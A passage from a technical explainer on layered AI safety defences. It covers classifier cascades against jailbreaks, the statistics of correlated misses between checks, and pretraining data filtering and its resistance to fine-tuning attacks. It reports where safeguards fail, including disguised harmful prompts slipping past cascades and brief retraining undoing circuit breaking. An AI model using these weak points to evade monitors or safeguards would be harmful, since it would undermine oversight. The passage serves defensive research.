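| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
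|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, which is correct if the baseline is the published 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% measured for the rebuilt older pair, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less often.

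The vulnerability counts are small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems had 8 in total, while the older rate predicts about 19. That is good evidence that they are safer than the older pair, but it doesn't show which of them is safest.

A separate test gives better evidence for combining the two detectors' scores. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, nearly as few as against the stronger classifier. Averaging the two scores stopped substantially more attacks than either detector alone, without refusing more of the ordinary conversations. Averaging the scores of two separate classifiers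 helped much less.

The likely reason is that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

### GuardChain and the width of the uncertainty band

If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the stronger classifier never receives it. GuardChain, a filter for harmful prompts, shows how much this can matter. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages, each requiring more computation than the last: a search for fixed text patterns, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and a small neural network.

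Each GuardChain stage can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it. In the standard setting, a score above 0.65 means block, a score below 0.35 means allow, and anything in between goes to the next stage. This is close to a third medical rule, "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an unclear first result take a second test. Anthropic's probe can allow an exchange by itself but can't block one. GuardChain's early stages can do both, so if one wrongly blocks or allows a prompt, no later stage can correct it.

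On prompts similar to its training data, the word-frequency classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting the pattern search in front of it lowered F1 to 0.909, because the search settled about 18% of prompts and got some of them wrong. Adding the neural network raised F1 only to 0.911, since 1.9% of prompts reached it.

Prompts from unfamiliar sources were much harder. Of 3,196 harmful ones, the first two stages missed 2,307, or 72%. The neural network reduced this to 1,910, or 60%. Used alone, it would have missed only about 80, but in the full system it received about 670 prompts. More than 1,600 of the 1,910 misses never reached it because the word-frequency classifier had passed them with high confidence. However, the neural network alone wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in this test, while the full system flagged 7.

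Widening the band sends more prompts to the neural network, which takes more compute but catches more harmful prompts. Majhi and colleagues measured this on harmful prompts disguised by altered spelling, using two word-frequency classifiers (LightGBM and SVM) ahead of the network. The miss rates below are calculated from their published precision and F1 scores.

| Band around 0.5 | Escalated, LightGBM | Missed, LightGBM | Escalated, SVM | Missed, SVM |
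|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 3.6% | 79% | 6.1% | 66% |
| ±0.15 | 11.3% | 72% | 19.3% | 56% |
| ±0.25 | 20.0% | 65% | 35.9% | 42% |
| ±0.35 | 34.4% | 51% | 54.6% | 26% |

In the main test on disguised prompts, LightGBM alone missed only about 6%, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of widening the band than of how many attacks GuardChain would miss in use. A wide band is mainly useful against unfamiliar attacks. On familiar prompts, widening it from ±0.05 to ±0.15 made almost no difference to accuracy and added less than a millisecond.

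Widening the band can raise the error rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a similar design at Google DeepMind for detecting requests about cyberattacks. A probe decides the clear cases, and a language model decides those that score between two thresholds, which need not be equally far from the middle. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running the language model on everything. Sending many more raised the error rate again, presumably because the language model then replaced some of the probe's correct decisions with wrong ones.

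The test had wide margins of error, and the best band depends on which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so a developer more worried about misses would choose different thresholds.

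## Why miss rates rarely multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives their joint miss rate only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. In practice, checks often miss the same hazards, and the joint miss rate can then be several times higher than the product. Software engineers worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether programs written by separate teams would fail on different inputs.

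### The formula for two checks

Write p₁ and p₂ for the miss rates of two checks and φ (phi) for the correlation between their misses. φ is 0 if the misses are uncorrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same hazards. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each check, a hazard scores 1 if the check misses it and 0 if the check stops it. The covariance of the two checks' scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives φ, and rearranging gives the formula. It holds whatever makes the checks miss, as long as both examine the same input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that this condition fails if an earlier safeguard rewrites the prompt before a later one reads it.

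For two checks that each miss 10% of hazards, the formula gives these results:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of one check's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The middle value is realistic, because *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models that judged the same agent actions. At that level, the pair misses nearly five times as many hazards as multiplication predicts, but the extra check still roughly halves the number of misses.

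Under a veto rule, correlated misses raise the combined miss rate, but correlated false alarms lower the combined false alarm rate. Two checks that each object to 5% of harmless cases will block 9.75% of them if their false alarms are independent, but only 7.7% if the correlation (φ) is 0.43, because they more often object to the same cases.

### Limits when the correlation is unknown

A developer who knows only the separate miss rates can still bound the joint rate. It cannot exceed the lowest single miss rate, because a hazard that gets past every check must get past the best one. For two checks, it can be as low as zero unless their miss rates add up to more than 100%. Two checks with miss rates of 2% and 10% could therefore miss anywhere from 0% to 2% of hazards together. Multiplying the rates gives 0.2%, but separate tests guarantee only that the joint rate is at most 2%, which the better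 check achieves alone.

Unequal miss rates also limit φ. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is

φ(max) = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For miss rates of 2% and 10%, φ can be at most 0.43. At that maximum, the weaker check misses everything the better one misses, so it adds no protection. If two checks each miss 10% and have the same φ, each still catches about half of what the other misses. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its maximum for each pair.

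With three or more checks, knowing φ for every pair is not enough to predict the combined miss rate. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of hazards and φ is 0 for every pair, so both checks in any pair miss the same 1%. The share of hazards that gets past all three can then be anywhere from 0%, if each pair misses different hazards, to 1%, if every pair misses the same ones. Independence would give 0.1%. To predict how a larger stack behaves, we need to know how the chance of a miss varies from case to case.

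### Case difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run several separately written programs and take a majority vote. They showed that programs written by teams with no contact can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

Two coins illustrate why multiplying miss rates can give the wrong answer. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that multiplication gives. The probability is higher because the condition changes both coins' chances together, even though neither coin affects the other.

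The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Imagine all the checks that developers might have built by a certain method. Let θ(x), the difficulty of hazard x, be the share of those checks that would miss it. If we pick two of these checks independently, both miss hazard x with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of this square over all hazards. Write E for an average over hazards and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies. Then

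joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the miss rates. Because the variance is never negative, the average joint miss rate is at least this product, and the two are equal only if every hazard is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications. Making hazards easier to catch on average makes misses independent only if it also removes the variation in difficulty.

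For example, suppose that 10% of hazards are hard to catch, and that each check misses 60% of those and 1% of the rest. Each check then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9% of all hazards. Two checks together miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%, but multiplying their miss rates gives 0.48%. Three together miss 2.2%, but multiplying gives 0.03%. It would take twelve such checks to get the miss rate down to 0.03%.

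Miss rates rarely multiply because a miss is evidence that the hazard is hard to detect. Before any check runs, a hazard has a 10% chance of being hard to detect. After one check misses it, that chance rises to 87%, so a second check misses it 52% of the time instead of 6.9%. After two misses, the hazard is almost certainly hard to detect, and each further check misses it about 60% of the time.

In this example, the correlation between the two checks (φ) is 0.49, even though they share no flaw. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that two checks share a flaw, since the difficulty of the cases may explain it.

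A few hard cases can greatly increase how often two checks fail together, even if failures are rare overall. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the rest each have a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates.

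Hard cases can weaken majority voting even more than a veto. In the example where a single check misses 6.9% of hazards, a vote among three checks misses 6.5%, whereas independence would give 1.4%. A vote among seven misses 7.1%, which is worse than one check, because most checks miss the hard cases and adding voters makes a wrong majority on them more likely. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for software whenever some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail. Even without such inputs, voting can be much less reliable than independence implies. In one of their examples, each program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Under independence, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs, but allowing for differences in difficulty raised the number of programs needed for that failure rate to 17.

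These results are averages over all the checks that developers might have built, so two particular checks may miss entirely different hazards. The model gives a reason not to assume independence by default, but only testing the actual pair can show how well the two checks work together.

### Checks that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program came from the same population, so all of them found the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Write θA and θB for the difficulty of a hazard for checks built by methods A and B. The average joint miss rate becomes

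E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance (Cov) replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the pair's joint miss rate is lower than the product of their individual miss rates.

To see how much this matters, take two methods whose checks both miss 6.9% of hazards, with a hard tenth and an easy nine-tenths as before. The joint miss rate depends on how far the hard cases overlap:

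| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3.6% |
| Half | 1.9% |
| A tenth, as expected by chance | 0.48% |
| None | 0.13% |

A different check can be valuable even if it is much weaker. If a developer already has one check from method A, adding a second from the same method lowers the joint miss rate to 3.6%. An unrelated check that is equally likely to miss any hazard would achieve the same joint rate if it missed 52% of hazards. If it missed more than that, the second check from method A would be the better choice, even though it shares the first one's weaknesses.

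Littlewood and Miller argue that different decisions during development are likely to lead to different behaviour, but using a different method doesn't guarantee a low covariance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that look for flaws in it. If a property such as the complexity of the code makes a case harder for both, the covariance cannot be negative. Two methods will miss fewer cases together than independence predicts only if the cases that are harder for one tend to be easier for the other.

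Littlewood and Miller searched existing data and found negative covariance in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs, but positive covariance in data from naturally occurring errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the planted-error case rather contrived and conclude that no current evidence could justify assuming negative covariance in a real system. They still recommend using different methods where possible. For example, if a developer can afford five parallel versions and has three equally good methods, splitting the versions two, two and one among the methods is better than three, one and one.

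### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The data on naturally occurring errors came from a large test of independence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, asked students to write 27 programs to the same specification, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

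Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. This required checking 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle. Every program first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Each program had a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further random tests. They compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

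The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, at least two would have failed on only about 126 tests. Chance could not plausibly explain a tenfold excess, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

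The shared failures involved programs from both universities. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the two that Knight and Leveson describe in detail were subtle mistakes in mathematics. One concerned how to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the point chosen. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. All 37 failures were among the 231, so the two programs' joint failure rate for this fault was as high as it could be, given their individual rates.

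### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had led the development of this approach to software, known as N-version programming, and from three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson's process was too casual to count as N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes his intended process, in which a coordinating team handles all questions in writing, the programming teams may not contact one another, and the specification can require them to use different algorithms, languages and tools. The critics also cited a UCLA project in which six programs had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

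*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults does not test independence. Many of the faults behind the shared failures in the original experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, yet they caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA project had not published the failure data needed to test for this. Knight and Leveson also cite a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method close to the one the critics favoured and included one of the critics. That study also found that the programs did not fail independently.

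The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. But they did not conclude that using several programs was pointless, and their data show a clear benefit. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40, a seventeenfold improvement. Their failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on only about one if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain is not guaranteed for a particular system.

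Aircraft makers have differed over whether the benefit of separately developed software outweighs the drawbacks. Airbus uses it in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115.

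Using different tools did not reliably produce different failures. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs had failed at least once. In 87 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. These circles differ if the points form an obtuse triangle.

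Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, because two or more of their members shared the same fault and voting could not remove a mistake that most of the group had made.

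### The beta-factor model

A single event can also disable several parts at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one form of vibration damaged all three parts of a system with triple backup. The beta-factor model, a standard way to include such common causes in a calculation, assumes that a fixed share β (beta) of each part's failures comes from causes that make all the parts fail together.

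Suppose that several similar checks each miss a share p of hazards. A common cause accounts for a share β of these misses, so a share βp of all hazards gets past every check. If the checks miss the remaining hazards independently, each with probability q, the joint miss rate of n checks is

βp + (1 − βp) × qⁿ, where q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp)

The value of q keeps each check's overall miss rate at p. As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, but βp stays the same. It is a floor that no number of similar checks can lower. With p at 10% and β at 0.1, the floor is 1%:

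| Number of similar checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The third check removes less than half of the remaining misses, and the fourth removes almost none. Yet φ between any two of these checks is only 0.09, so a small test could easily fail to detect the dependence.

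The beta-factor model is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's in which difficulty is 1 for hazards that defeat every check and q for all others. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, makes a similar connection for hardware, where parts may fail together because some operating conditions are harder on all of them.

The miss rate has a floor only if some hazards have a difficulty of exactly 1. In the earlier example of case difficulty, the hardest cases got past each check 60% of the time. Two of those checks missed 3.6% of hazards, twice as many as two checks in the beta-factor example. But ten of them would miss only 0.06%, while ten in the beta-factor example would still miss 1%. A stack with a high correlation between pairs can therefore be safer than one with a low correlation, if the developer adds enough checks. The developer cannot tell which kind of stack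 they have by measuring φ for two checks.

Real common causes do not always affect every check. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no test caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a model in which shared causes defeat all of them would have overestimated how often a large group fails together. That assumption is more realistic for checks that all depend on one component, such as several monitors built on the same AI model.

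To get below the floor, a developer has to reduce the common cause or add a check that the common cause does not affect. In the beta-factor example, adding eight more similar checks to the first two lowers the joint miss rate from 1.82% to 1.00%. Adding one independent check that misses 10% of hazards instead lowers it to 0.18%. Even an independent check that misses half of all hazards lowers it to 0.91%, which is lower than any number of similar checks could achieve.

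## Data curation and safety training as successive layers

Data filtering can raise or lower the miss rate of safety training, because safety training starts from the model trained on the filtered text. This is true even though the two layers seem unlikely to share a common cause of failure, since filtering limits what a model knows and safety training changes how it responds.

### A keyword list followed by a classifier

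In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. As a proxy for that knowledge, they used published research on subjects such as virology, which is harmless in itself but which a weapon-maker would need to understand.

Their filter has two steps. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model compiled from about 15,000 research papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training text, as about 92% of web documents did. In tests, this step caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The second step is a classifier that checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training text. As with any escalation rule, a target document stays in if either step misses it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore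 set the classifier to remove a document if any part of it scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Building both steps and running them on all the text took 0.83% of the compute needed to train one model.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch. Each model was trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference should come from the filter. The "strong" filter used the keyword list alone and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

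The researchers measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Training text | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, options hidden | General knowledge |
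|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden and somewhat better when they could see the options, so they either kept some knowledge or found other clues in the answers. The weak filter barely reduced general knowledge, even though both filters removed many harmless documents.

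### Resistance to further training

Because anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models learned some of what they had missed, but they still scored below the unfiltered model.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-training method, meaning one used after a model has learned to predict text. It trains the model so that harmful material pushes its internal activity far from the usual pattern, which scrambles its processing of that material. Activity on harmless text stays about the same. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed proxy knowledge about as well as filtering did, but a small amount of further training returned the model to the unfiltered level. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia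 text undid circuit breaking, while it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. In earlier studies, other post-training methods stopped working within several hundred training steps or fewer, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

This is probably because post-training methods leave most of the knowledge in the weights, where a small change can expose it again, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from scratch.

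EleutherAI, which led the research, calls the result tamper resistance, as distinct from robustness, in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*. It doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, but they haven't measured how much that difficulty would slow a real attacker.

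How long a filter's effect lasts also depends on the subject and the model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained smaller models, with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter removed the most medical fifth of the training text. The largest model with a document filter alone needed about 100,000 tokens from medical papers before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. This measure differs from a quiz score, and medicine is a much broader subject than the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, but the figure of 300 million tokens clearly doesn't apply to filtering in general.

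Glarou and Jaggi also tested additions to the filter. The most effective one used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

| Protection, largest model | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million |
| Document filter, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
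| Filter on individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Document filter with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Unlearning, a post-training method that scrambles how the model represents a subject, raised the number of tokens the model needed to catch up by only about half. Suppression during pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, raised it twentyfold. The multiple grew with model size, from three in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. However, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and none of the methods stopped it from catching up.

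*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information cannot fully explain why the *Deep Ignorance* models recovered so slowly. If that is correct, a filter's resistance to one kind of tampering may be a poor guide to its resistance to others. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say their tests give only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

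Data filtering also works for models that don't use ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of protein language models mainly harmed performance on viral protein tasks, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

### Circuit breaking as a second layer

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. Many chatbots search the web, so a deployed model may still read dangerous information that it never learned.

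O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of research papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Models with circuit breaking did much worse on these open-book questions, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject, whether the information comes from training or from the prompt.

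Each layer therefore compensates for a weakness in the other. The filter withstands further training that quickly undoes circuit breaking, while circuit breaking reduces the model's use of information that the filter cannot keep out. Models with both layers were also harder to manipulate than models with only one, whether through example questions in the prompt or interference with their internal activity. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every combined attack.

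The researchers also tested a third layer. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the false versions into the last phase of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one with no beliefs. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy test, possibly because they made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

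A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version connected to a database of sensitive material, and giving other users the same model without the database.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences but recommends defence in depth, partly because a model can still use dangerous information someone gives it. It adds that researchers have not established which training content leads to which abilities.

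Developers already use the two stages together, though not always against the same hazards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering that removes duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training. The developer then trained a separate copy of the model for safety and merged what it had learned into the final model. Filters for individual harms are planned but not yet in place, so safety training is the only one of the two layers that addresses requests about weapons.

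### When filtering weakens the next layer

Removing harmful text from training data can make a model harder to correct afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, in amounts from 0% to 25%. They then applied several methods for making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

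| Method applied after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |

Before correction, the model trained on toxic posts was more toxic than the one trained without them. After correction, it was less toxic in every case, although the gain from training on example answers was small. The largest gains came from steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Raising the share of toxic text above 10% made steering less effective again.

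Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its internal activity, so a rare concept shares a direction with others. Training on more examples of toxicity makes the concept more distinct, so steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else. In support of this, probes recognised toxic text slightly but reliably better in a model trained on 25% toxic text than in the clean one.

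The parallel formula can include this effect. Suppose a filter leaves a share f of a hazard. A later check misses a share m of the hazard if there was no filter, and a share m′ if there was one. The pair does better with the filter only if

f × m′ < m

We can use the toxicity scores to estimate these shares roughly. Filtering out the toxic posts lowered the uncorrected score from 49.5 to 41.4, so f is 0.84. Weak steering left 33% of the toxicity in the model trained on the posts (m) and 88% in the model trained without them (m′). The product f × m′ is 0.73, more than twice m, so the filter made the final output more toxic. If we had assumed that steering works equally well on both models, we would have concluded that the filter helps.

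Weak steering gives better evidence than strong steering because it did about the same small damage to both models' general language ability. Strong steering did more damage to the model trained with toxic text, so part of that model's very low score may reflect that damage. The researchers also tried to make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with toxic text, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance.

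In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a wider range of harmful text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text, gave each the same safety training, and then trained them briefly on school maths problems. Such harmless extra training is common and can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards. Each of the last three rows adds to the one before.

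| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus careful rewrites of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their rewrites kept the facts but added context. For example, one turned a page of lynching photographs into a conversation between a parent and child about racism. The safe-only text may also have lost useful facts and variety, so the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% could have more than one cause. The improvements from the added material are larger and easier to interpret.

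### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked well and combined well with a later layer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. Knowledge, such as how to carry out a laboratory procedure, is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. A tendency, such as writing abusively or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise information, so a model can learn it from many sources or adopt it when prompted. To resist a tendency, the model may need to recognise it. On this view, developers should filter out dangerous knowledge but teach models about bad behaviour.

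The evidence for this hypothesis is limited. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from Maini and colleagues, one of them trained only on filtered text. The filtered model was slightly more resistant to further training but much easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis, but the models were small, and the researchers warn that larger ones may behave differently. The studies of knowledge and of tendencies also used different models, filters and tests, any of which could explain some of the difference.

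Work from 2026 supports part of the hypothesis. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI produced most of the improvement. Also filtering out existing discussion of AI brought only marginal gains, and none in one training setup. The paper concludes that such gains don't justify the complexity of large-scale filtering or the risk of losing useful text. Filtering aimed at a tendency therefore had little effect in this experiment, but it did not backfire as it had for Maini and colleagues. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also goes beyond removal by inserting short reflections on safety into the training text at regular intervals.

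How a developer filters may matter as much as what the filter targets. A harmless document can contain a few unwanted words, and removing the whole document loses the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens made later refusal training work better, while filtering whole documents did worse. This complicates the division between knowledge and tendencies, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. A token filter leaves in much of the surrounding text, which may be enough for recognition.

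### When to start safety work

Safety training at the end of development can look more secure than it is. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, harmful requests succeeded at similarly low rates against models with and without safety-focused pretraining just after safety training. After further training on maths problems, the success rate nearly quadrupled against the ordinary model but rose only slightly against the one with safety-focused pretraining.

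The same technique had a longer-lasting effect when it was applied earlier in training. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful training text, so the model learned to associate the marker with such text. When the model writes a reply, a method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. After the maths training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded if the markers had been used in pretraining, compared with about 30% if they had been used only in the later safety training.

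Introducing safety interventions earlier isn't always better, however. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They started each model on safe text only, then added the rewrites, refusals and markers after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. They tested each model straight after pretraining, after standard safety training, and after a subsequent round of maths problems.

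The best starting point depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest both before and after safety training, and a start at about 20% was best after the maths problems. With SafeBeam, a start at 0% was best at all three points, probably because it relies on a strong association between the marker and harmful text, which takes time to build. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, in line with the earlier findings on filtering.

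Improving safety did not make the models much less useful. Under ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% answered slightly more harmless requests than those that started later or never. With SafeBeam, an early start led to slightly more false refusals, but the remaining answers were more often helpful. Average scores on general tests ranged from 35.6% for a start at 60% to 37.2% for a start at 0%.

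Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn from safety material, though they did not test this explanation. Their design also has a confound, because a model that starts on safety material earlier sees more of it in total. They point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

Glarou and Jaggi avoided that confound in their test of timing by giving every model the same number of suppression steps. At all three model sizes, starting after 60% of pretraining made medical knowledge hardest to regain. Starting at the beginning did less damage to knowledge of biology at every size, but it kept about 83% of that resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest, which had 521 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes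 more attractive as models grow, but these shares do not rise steadily with size.

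## Evaluation and release gates: what a passed test adds

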